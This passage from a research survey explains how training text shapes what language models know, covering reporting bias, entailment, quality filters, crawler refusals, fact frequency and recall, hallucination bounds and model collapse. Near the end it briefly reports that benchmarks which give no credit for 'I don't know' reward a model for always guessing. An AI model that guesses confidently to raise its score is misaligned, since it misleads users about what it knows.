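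Writers' tendency to leave out likely events could produce this pattern. Suppose nannies tutor boys 50 times as often as boys tutor nannies, but a writer is 20 times as likely to mention the second event because it is odd. The ratio in the text shrinks from 50:1 to 2.5:1. If the oddity made a mention 100 times as likely, boys tutoring nannies would appear more often in print. Over-reporting can't blur the line between possible and impossible events in the same way, because an impossible event, such as a laptop buying a teacher, never happens and so is described as real only in fiction, jokes and errors.

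Another possible cause is that a model can reject the laptop sentence just by learning that objects don't buy things, while rejecting the nanny sentence requires knowledge of who usually tutors whom. This shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because in both versions of the actor sentences a person acts on a thing, and the models still did worse on them than on the laptop sentences. It's also possible that the models did worse because some of the unlikely events were less clearly unlikely. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the two versions differed by 0.78 on average for the laptop kind and only 0.38 for the nanny kind.

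A sentence's probability also depends heavily on word choice. When Kauf and colleagues replaced the words with near-synonyms, people's ratings of the old and new sentences correlated at 0.90, but the highest correlation for any model's scores was 0.56. A rare word such as "milliner" lowers a sentence's probability whether or not the event it describes is plausible.

Larger models did steadily better on the nanny pairs, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, fell short of humans. This suggests that some of the gap came from incomplete learning, since a perfect predictor of a skewed corpus would reproduce the skew. Kauf and colleagues did not vary how often writers reported each event, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from reporting bias.

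### Omission as evidence

A reader who knows writers' habits should be more confident that a banana is yellow when the text doesn't mention its colour. Suppose that 90% of the bananas in a body of fiction are yellow and the rest green, and that writers state the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 40% of the green ones. Out of 1,000 bananas, writers call 9 yellow and 40 green, about the ratio in Google's books. Of the other 951, 891 are yellow, or 94%, compared with 90% of all the bananas.

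Paik and colleagues' counts show this pattern in real text. In books, a colour word precedes 6% of mentions of single-colour objects, 10% of mentions of objects with a few typical colours, and 20% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. A predictor could learn from these rates alone that carrots vary less in colour than shirts do, but it would need other clues to learn that carrots are orange.

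Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of clue to what writers leave unsaid. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "The tree had no branches" would be pointless if most trees had none. A predictor that learned when writers use "but" would have to learn something about what writers expect. Other clues are weaker, such as a mention of a blue pencil, which suggests only that pencils are not always blue.

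### What an ideal predictor would know about meaning

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) turned this argument into a theorem about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". A writer who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat", because it tells the reader nothing new, but might well add "One is orange".

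Redundancy is not the only reason a sentence might be rare, so the theorem compares each sentence with its own repetition. It assumes that writers weigh information against effort. After writing x, a writer with beliefs w adds sentence y with a probability proportional to exp(αI − c), where I is the information that y would add, c is the cost of writing y, and α sets how much information matters. If x entails y, then I is zero, so the odds of adding y, as opposed to stopping, depend only on y's cost. The same holds for a writer who has just written y and considers repeating it. The two sets of odds are therefore equal:

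p(x, then y) / p(x, then end) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then end)

Suppose that after writing "I have a cat", writers repeat it once for every 1,000 times they stop there. If, after writing "I have two cats", they also add "I have a cat" once for every 1,000 times they stop, the test indicates that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". An ideal predictor of such writers would get all four probabilities right, so anyone could infer the entailment from its outputs. In an erratum, the researchers noted that the test can give a false positive for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

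The theorem concerns meaning and has little bearing on truth. It assumes that writers say what they believe, and text from a population with consistent but false beliefs about cats would reveal the same entailments. Merrill and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a relation between meanings can be recovered from text probabilities if any change in that relation would change the probability of some text. The two towns with identical diaries did not meet this condition. The general proof gives no method for recovering the relation.

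Counting sentences would require far too much text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that the test needs about 10 billion sentences of training text for sentences of four words, roughly what GPT-3 had, and 10 million times as much for sentences of ten words. A language model might estimate the missing probabilities by generalising, but log loss only slightly penalises errors in the probability of an immediate repetition, because writers so seldom produce one. In an artificial language with seven possible utterances, a simple model did distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance.

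### People repeat themselves

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The test's score predicted entailment well above chance, but in the wrong direction. Entailed sentences tended to be more likely than the theory allowed, rather than less likely as expected. On the general collections, models that predicted text better showed this reversed pattern more strongly. The original version of the test worked better only for some constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

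The researchers then looked for redundancy in real text. They took runs of six sentences, used two classifiers to find cases where the first five entailed the sixth, and checked the results by hand. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. By a conservative estimate, writers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most one entailed sentence in about 22,000, or 0.005%.

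About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated something, often for emphasis. One restaurant reviewer, for example, complained of a lemon in a beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% of the redundant sentences were summaries or conclusions. For example, a reviewer described watery oysters at length, then said they were disappointing.

The reversal probably doesn't come from writers repeating themselves in case readers miss something, because it persisted when the researchers derived a version of the test that corrects for such repetition. They think explanations are a better candidate. If a premise makes a conclusion easier to take in, writers will often state both, so entailed sentences will become more common after the sentences that entail them. This account does not yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently, and errors in the models' probabilities could also have contributed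 to the reversal.

The 2022 theorem assumed the wrong kind of writer, but the models' probabilities still contained information about entailment. The researchers had to reverse the test to extract it, and they knew to do so only because they had pairs that people had already labelled.

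## Web pages kept or discarded by quality filters

Developers choose which published web pages to train a model on. They discard most of the web, and one well-known recipe keeps only about 2% of the text it starts with. The factor k(x) in the formula for the generating process represents these choices. They can favour true statements only if some feature of a page's wording or source is correlated with truth.

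### From a web crawl to a corpus

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2008. A program first extracts the text from each page's code. A classifier then estimates how likely the text is to be English, and developers of an English model drop pages that score below a cutoff.

Developers next apply hand-written rules, which *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) groups by the information they need. Some use only the web address and drop sites on a blocklist. Others use the page's text. The rules for Gopher, a 2021 model, require 50 to 100,000 words, an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and no more than 30% duplicated lines. Developers also compare pages with each other and remove near-copies.

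Many developers then score the remaining pages with another model, such as a classifier trained to tell text they consider good from ordinary web text, or one trained on a language model's ratings of how educational each page is. They also divide the corpus into domains, such as sources or topics, and decide how heavily to sample each. One method trains small models on many mixtures and uses the results to predict the best mixture for the large model. The order of these steps varies.

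In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several common filters to a random sample of Common Crawl text. The first three rows show each filter used alone.

| Filter | Share of text kept |
|---|---|
| English classifier | 28.2% |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| All the rules of RefinedWeb, an open corpus | 13% |
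| RefinedWeb rules, removal of copies and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. As Xu and colleagues note, the rules capture only surface properties of a page, and style can also affect the classifiers' decisions. When researchers rephrased documents in the style of Wikipedia, a widely used classifier of educational value reversed its decision on about 7% of them.

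### Reliable and unreliable news

The best-known test of whether a quality filter favours accurate sources concerns the filter for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt that filter from OpenAI's description. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier used only the words and short phrases in each text, and it classified new text correctly 92% of the time.

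The researchers then scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as highly factual and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With this many articles, that p-value implies that the shares of the two sets scoring above any cutoff differ by at most about 2 percentage points, so a filter that kept half of the reliable outlets' articles would keep between 48% and 52% of the others. The fact-checkers rated outlets rather than individual articles, and unreliable outlets also print true stories, so the test could miss a preference for true articles within an outlet.

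Topic affected the filter's scores much more. Among opinion pieces in American high-school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, on a scale of 100, than those about food. The filter's scores for essays from an English-language exam correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks, but the question each student had answered predicted the filter's scores well.

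The filter also tended to give higher scores to students' writing from schools in more urban areas and areas with higher home values. Gururangan and colleagues averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and compared them with census data. A doubling of local home values was associated with a 1-point rise in a school's average score, as was a 14-percentage-point increase in the share of people living in urban areas. These effects are modest, and all the school and neighbourhood measures together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

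### Home inspectors and correspondents

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected pages describing the owners of 10.3 million websites, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. If a developer used a filter like GPT-3's to drop the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites would be removed. Keeping only the top 10% would retain 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites.

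Each filter's preferences depended on what its developers had used as examples of good text. Classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia scored news sites highly, while one trained on Wikipedia itself favoured research, film and music.

Language classifiers had a geographical bias. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and in others the classifier misclassified local names as foreign text. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP. Contrary to their expectation, nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations.

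Selecting pages only by topic doesn't change the proportion of errors within a topic, but it may remove rare facts about a disfavoured topic entirely. Both studies measured only which pages a filter would keep and didn't train a language model on the results, so they don't show how much this selection changes what a model learns.

### Sites that refuse crawlers

Site owners can also keep their pages out of a corpus. In a file called robots.txt, they can list the crawlers, or page-collecting programs, that they are asking to stay away from some or all of a site. Crawlers can ignore the request.

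In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced three open corpora back to their source websites and examined the history of about 14,000 of those sites. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites that fully barred at least one AI developer's or web archive's crawler. By April 2024, that share had risen to 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, and it reached nearly 45% for news sites in that group.

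News sites make up half of these largest sources but only 5% of a random sample of sites. Websites of organisations or individuals make up 71% of that sample. Longpre and colleagues therefore expected that respecting the refusals would shift a corpus from news, forums and social media towards organisations' sites and online shops. The refusals should also make the news in a corpus older, because Common Crawl applies them only when it visits a page and keeps what it collected before.

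Later surveys show that refusal rates vary widely with the kind of site. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reports that 81% of top American news sites and 77% of British ones block crawlers that collect training data. But young software companies want people to find them. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the files of 569 such companies in October 2026 and found that only 3.2% blocked any training crawler. The researchers' company sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers.

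Blocking AI crawlers matters most for a corpus's accuracy when unreliable sites do it less often than reliable ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that a fact-checking organisation rates as sources of misinformation. By May 2025, 60% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler completely, up from 23% in September 2023. The share was 9% for the misinformation sites.

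Among reputable sites, 53% refused GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training data for OpenAI, compared with 5% of misinformation sites. Suppose that 90 of every 100 news pages come from reputable sites and 10 from misinformation sites, and that refusals affect pages in the same proportions as sites. If GPTBot obeys the refusals, about 42 reputable pages and 9.5 misinformation pages remain, which raises the share from misinformation sites from 10% to 18%. Nobody has written anything new, but a predictor that can't tell the two kinds of site apart will give false claims more probability than if it had trained on all the pages.

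This calculation probably overstates the change, because some sites block crawlers whatever their robots.txt file says. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, 25% of reputable sites and 26% of misinformation sites blocked the requests. The researchers also had no access to the developers' training data, so they could not check which sites' pages ended up in it.

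### Models trained without the refusing sites

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how excluding websites that bar AI crawlers affects trained models. They removed every site that had such a bar as of January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages selected for educational value. This cut the text by 8%. The share of news articles fell and that of personal blogs rose, but the overall mixture changed little. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, using 100 billion tokens.

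On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the refusing sites averaged 42.8%, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%. Fan and colleagues trained a third model after also removing 1,158 news publishers, and it averaged 42.6%. It did no worse on questions about politics or recently changed facts, where news should help most.

Republication is one likely reason. Removing the refusing sites reduced the proportion of documents sharing a long passage with *The New York Times* by only a quarter, because other sites had copied the articles. The model trained without the refusing sites did do worse on claims altered to mislead language models, and Fan and colleagues attribute this to the loss of newspaper articles.

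The researchers also found a gap in medicine. During the last part of a much longer training run, they added back the medical sites that had refused, and accuracy on questions about public health and science rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter run, it rose by only 0.6 points.

These results suggest that refusals had done little damage to small models by early 2025. They are weaker evidence about misinformation, because a corpus selected for educational value probably had few misinformation sites to begin with. Larger models can store more rare facts, so they might lose more when the sources of those facts disappear.

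### Training on the whole crawl

Filters reduce the amount of text as well as changing its content, and Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough computing power should use them. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made the five filtered versions listed in the first table. They trained models of between 15 million and 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text many times, and looked for the best result regardless of how much computing power it took.

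The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little computing power, but the best with models of 330 million parameters or more and long enough training. The main measure was log loss on three other corpora, two of which consist of filtered web pages. Models trained on unfiltered text thus became better at predicting filtered text than models trained only on filtered text.

The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on them might have done worse simply because they had too little text. Mohri and colleagues therefore ran that filter on about seven times as much text, but models trained on the unfiltered sample still did better.

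They also added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters and real web pages with the words shuffled. The smallest model did worse with either. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with shuffled pages than without them, even when they outnumbered the real pages several times. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". With eight times as much shuffled text as real text, the model had not caught up with the one trained without shuffled text by the end of training, though its loss was still falling.

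A large model can learn to treat junk as a separate kind of text. In one test, the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on the first word of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the page is shuffled. A well-written false sentence has no such sign. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages contained that claim.

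Filtering still makes sense for now, because the amount of training needed before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text grows faster than the amount of text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat filtering it with the RefinedWeb rules only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens.

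### When a filter would make answers more accurate

The experiment weakens one argument for filters, that low-quality text is harmful in itself. Training today is limited, and filters help mainly by concentrating it on more useful text, which is different from removing falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues measured log loss and accuracy on three sets of easy questions about everyday physics, social situations and school science. They did not test whether filtering changes how often a model repeats false claims.

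They do give a condition for when it should. Assume that a model matches the frequencies of the answers among similar passages in its corpus. If a filter keeps a share t of the correct passages and a share f of the wrong ones, then

odds of the correct answer after filtering = odds before × t / f

If 70% of the passages are correct, a filter that keeps correct and wrong passages at the same rate leaves that share at 70%, even if it keeps only 2% of them. A filter that keeps correct passages at twice the rate of wrong ones raises the share to 82%. The scores that Gururangan and colleagues found for reliable and unreliable outlets suggest that the two rates are similar for news, at least at moderate cutoffs.

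Filtering out wrong pages may help little with textbook facts. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting pages per question. The ratios were similar for biology and genetics, and they found no contradicting pages for world religions. Wrong pages are probably much more common for health rumours and political claims, so a filter could help more there if it could recognise them.

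## How often a fact is written and whether a model recalls it

Even a textbook fact that few web pages contradict may appear too rarely for a model to learn it.

An ideal predictor's recall of a fact would not depend on how often the fact is written. If every passage that gives Dante's birthplace says Florence, the corpus distribution puts all its probability on "Florence" there, whether there are two such passages or two million. Real models have limited capacity, and training reduces total loss over the corpus, so common facts count for more. Knowing a birthday, instead of spreading probability evenly over 365 days, saves a model 8.5 bits each time the date appears, or about 85,000 bits if it appears 10,000 times.

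### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how much a fact's frequency in the training text affects whether a model recalls it. They processed 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training corpora of the open model families BLOOM and GPT-Neo, with a program that recognises names of people, places and things. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is rough, since of 300 such documents that they checked by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

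Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

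The evidence suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who had the source text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. So did the GPT-Neo models when the researchers gave them the right paragraph from Wikipedia.

Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether having more relevant documents causes higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus. They picked 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every relevant document, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletions made little difference on questions that originally had few, because both models did badly on them.

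This is good evidence that the link is causal, although the second model was also trained less, which made it slightly worse in general. The experiment compares many documents with none, so it doesn't show how much each extra document adds.

Collecting text from more sources may not help much with rare facts. The researchers compared five corpora that different teams had built with different methods, and the rank correlations between their document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others, presumably because the same writing habits shaped them all.

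### A formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined the two influences in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automatic checker, from a company that Smith co-founded, compared each reference with library records, and another model judged whether it was relevant. A perfect list of real, relevant references scores 1. For 16 models whose sizes are public, the best fit was

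score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

Climate change is a frequent topic, with 1,222,665 works. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size term is 3.86 and the frequency term is 2.80, which gives z = 1.47 and a predicted score of 0.81. "School dropout prevention in rural areas" has only 32 works, so its frequency term is 0.69. For the same model, z falls to −0.64 and the predicted score to 0.35. The table lists the predicted scores for other model sizes.

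| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 33 trillion | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic. Their published coefficients give 33 trillion for that score, and a score of 0.92 at 50 trillion. Rounding in the coefficients is too small to explain the difference, but the fit is uncertain enough that changing the size coefficient alone by one standard error moves the answer to 18 or 66 trillion. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the models used in the fit, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters.

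DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model with 1.6 trillion parameters, offers a partial check on the predictions. It scored 0.90 on climate change, against a predicted 0.91, but only 0.43 on the rare topic, against a predicted 0.56. It uses only some of its parameters for each token, and models of this kind tended to fall below the curve.

By the formula, making a model ten times as large helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. This probably understates the value of repeating a fact, because a topic with more works also has more references to remember, so S only loosely measures how often any single reference appears. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers, which is a more direct sign that frequency matters. The real papers that the Llama 3.1 models named had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

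Smith and colleagues attribute the formula to how networks store facts. A network must represent more facts than it has separate dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network has less interference. This account fits the curve, but others could too. Size and frequency together explain 60% of the variation in scores, and the researchers did not vary either experimentally.

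When a fact is rarely written, models fill in a template with common words. One small model, Qwen3 8B, used the surname "Smith" in its references on all 24 topics.

### Stored but not recalled

A wrong answer can mean the model never stored the fact, or stored it but cannot produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues separated these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article up to the point where the answer appears and had it either continue the text or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task.

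To test recall, they asked four questions without giving the model the article. For example, two questions were about where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two were about which band played its first gig at that club. The second direction is usually harder, a pattern researchers call the reversal curse. A model had to answer all four questions correctly.

The researchers compared facts from the least visited fifth of the pages with facts from the most visited fifth. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro, one of the strongest of the 13 models tested.

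| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled directly, out of those stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled after reasoning, out of those stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Without reasoning first, the model stored and recalled about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. Storing rare facts as reliably as popular ones would raise the 60% only to 63%, while recalling the stored ones as reliably would raise it to 80%.

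In the strongest models, frequency mainly affects whether a question can bring out a fact that the model has already stored. In small models, it still has a large influence on whether the fact is stored at all. The Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. The model that Kandpal and colleagues retrained was also small by current standards.

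Log loss may explain this, because training rewards a model for predicting a fact in the contexts where writers state it. A rare fact may appear only in its own Wikipedia article, while a popular fact appears in many settings, some of them close to the question a user will ask. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, is consistent with this explanation. Its developers kept more factual documents and used models and fixed rules to restate factual passages in other forms. They report that these two changes together contributed most to the model's gains on factual questions, so the effect of the restatements alone is unclear.

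The tests make the gap between storage and recall look wide, because a fact counts as stored after one success out of two but as recalled only after four out of four. The same rules apply to both groups of facts, so they can't explain why the gap is so much wider for rare facts. The use of Wikipedia is a more serious limit, because even an unpopular page is probably well represented in these models' corpora, given that developers value Wikipedia highly and many sites copy it. Facts that appear once on an obscure web page could be missing from the models altogether.

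Across the models designed to reason, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. The facts need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. The models' answers also became more consistent, so chance variation is not the main cause. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11% to 12% of all the facts.

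### The same fact in twelve languages

A model can sometimes give a fact in one language but not in another, which also suggests that storing a fact isn't enough to recall it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an open model, OLMo-7B, at successive stages of its training on the same 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They also counted the documents in its corpus that mention both halves of each fact in each language.

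Across many facts, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's count and its chance of correct recall was 0.93 by the end of training. For single facts, predictions of recall based on a simple cutoff on the count were right 60% of the time in Spanish and 84% in Greek. The model learned common facts early. Its accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and hardly improved over the next 1.5 trillion.

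When the model could answer a question correctly in another language, it could nearly always do so in English too, but it often failed in other languages on questions it could answer in English. The exceptions were mostly questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is in. Some of these answers may have been correct by chance, but the model's internal representations of these questions matched those of the English versions more closely than they did for the rare facts it got wrong. This suggests that some knowledge did carry over from English.

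### Facts written once

Some facts never enter the corpus. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a minimum rate at which a base model invents such facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". In both proofs, the corpus contains no errors.

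Suppose a corpus consists of true statements of people's birthdays. Some people appear thousands of times, some once, and many never. To estimate the chance that the next statement will be about someone new, we can remove one statement at random and check whether its subject appears in the rest. The subject is missing only if that person appeared exactly once, so the share of statements about people who appear once is a good estimate of that chance. This method goes back to Alan Turing.

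If that share is 20%, about 20% of future statements will be about people the corpus never mentions. A model that matches the distribution must give about 20% of its probability to statements about such people. But it has no information about their birthdays, so it will be right only about once in 365 times, and nearly all of that 20% will go to false statements.

The model invents birthdays for people who never appear in the corpus. It may perfectly remember the birthdays of people who appear once, who are counted only to estimate how common the missing people are.

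A model that only repeated its corpus would make no errors. But it would give zero probability to a fifth of the statements that come next, so its log loss on new text would be infinite. To predict well, a model must give some probability to facts that aren't in its corpus.

The 2025 version of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know", and m is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays). With a billion examples and s at 20%, the second and third terms are about half a percentage point each, so the error rate is at least 19% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method whose error rate is at most about s, so the bound can't be much higher.

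The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability of the statements to which the model assigns a high probability with their real frequency. Training pushes δ towards zero because, when the total is too high or low, rescaling those probabilities reduces the log loss.

To prove the bound, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They test this classifier on a set of statements, half of them true and half random false ones. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice the classifier's. No classifier can reliably recognise a person's birthday if the training data contains no information about it, so the model must make errors too.

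### When the bound applies

The proof covers arbitrary facts, where each answer is random and unrelated to the others. It does not cover knowledge that follows a rule, such as arithmetic. It also assumes that users ask about people at the same rates as they appear in the corpus.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, state that the original framework defines a fact as any statement the source of the corpus could have produced, whether or not it is true. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This assumption often fails for real knowledge, because facts can be related. For example, a model that has learned one twin's birthday can work out the other's.

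Das and Srivastava also prove that a model cannot avoid the problem just by giving up calibration. Under the framework's assumptions, if it still produces statements that are not in its corpus, most of them will probably be false. It can avoid errors completely only if it never produces such statements.

A finished assistant can still avoid false answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent anything. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, but developers often judge their models by tests that discourage it. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. The researchers suggest announcing a penalty for wrong answers, so that guessing improves the expected score only above a stated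 level of confidence.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) responds to different proofs, based on the limits of computation. It shows that, with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a false answer can be made arbitrarily small. This is compatible with the birthday bound, because if a corpus mentioned everyone many times, few people would appear only once. But Kalai and Vempala observe that corpora often don't grow that way. When a few items are very common and many are rare, a roughly constant share can appear exactly once, however large the corpus becomes.

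*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) supports the bound with experiments on small simulated corpora. The rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples made the model less well calibrated and, in some cases, halved its false statements.

The bound can't explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala expect published papers to appear in a corpus several times, in reference lists, catalogues and their authors' CVs, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Yet many of the references that Smith and colleagues collected were false or garbled. Limited capacity and failures of recall are more likely causes of these errors.

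### Corpora that earlier models wrote

Even an error-free corpus would gain errors once base models wrote part of the text that later models learn from. If a model wrote half of the birthday statements in the next corpus and got 20% of those wrong, 10% of all the birthday statements would be false.

Rare facts can also disappear by chance. An item with frequency π is absent from a sample of n with probability (1 − π)ⁿ (Le, 2026, *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*). If a fact appears in 1 document in 10,000, the probability that it is missing from a fresh sample of 10,000 documents is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%.

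Suppose a model learns the frequencies in this sample perfectly and writes the next 10,000 documents, and each later model does the same with the previous model's documents. The chance that the fact has disappeared rises to 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. Facts that disappear cannot return, and those that survive become more common. An error has the same chance of surviving as an equally rare fact.

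Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, named this process model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, fine-tuned the original model on the replacement, and repeated the cycle. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The first model scored 34 on real text, and later ones scored 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers instead kept a random 10% of the original text in each round and trained for longer, performance fell only slightly.

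They also generated text by searching for the most probable continuations. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), settings that favour probable words remove rare items from generated text, so this choice probably made the loss worse than random sampling would have.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) challenges the assumption that new text replaces old text. Human writing stays on the web as model-written text accumulates beside it. When the researchers trained models on a mixture that grew this way, collapse no longer occurred.

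Le compared several versions of the process, using a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. The first corpus came from either *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick*. The table shows the share of the first corpus's rare words that remained after 12 rounds.

| Content of later corpora | *On the Origin of Species* | *Moby-Dick* |
|---|---|---|
| Model text only | 20% | 18% |
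| 10% fresh text from the book | 49% | 47% |
| 30% fresh text from the book | 75% | 73% |
| 50% fresh text from the book | 86% | 87% |
| All earlier corpora kept | 100% | 100% |

A calculation that accounted only for words lost by chance predicted the results to within 3 percentage points in every round, both with fresh text and with model text only. Keeping all the earlier text preserved every rare word, though perplexity on human text still rose by 30% to 40%. Some quality filters greatly increased the loss of rare words. When Le kept only the generated text that best resembled a separate sample of the book, 1% to 2% of the rare words survived.

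The simple calculation predicted that OPT-125m would retain 33% of the rare words after ten rounds of training on its own text, but it retained 59%. Every round began from the same pretrained model, which had learned many of these words from its original corpus and could reintroduce them.

Later theory broadly supports the view that collapse is avoidable. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) shows that repeated training can remain stable as long as every round includes some real data. It also notes that people select and edit much of what models write before publishing it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% of model-written text can stop a model from improving. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a model can stop improving without getting worse. The same review cites a 2025 argument that many catastrophic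 predictions depend on unrealistic training.

Old text helps keep rare facts from being lost, but it doesn't contain new ones. Le also trained models on 2,000 fictional facts, some of which changed between rounds. The faster the facts changed, the less accurate the models became and the more often they gave outdated answers. Models that started from the previous round's weights remembered more when the facts stayed fixed, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed. People therefore have to keep finding out what is true now and writing it down, but they have less reason to do so when they can ask a model.

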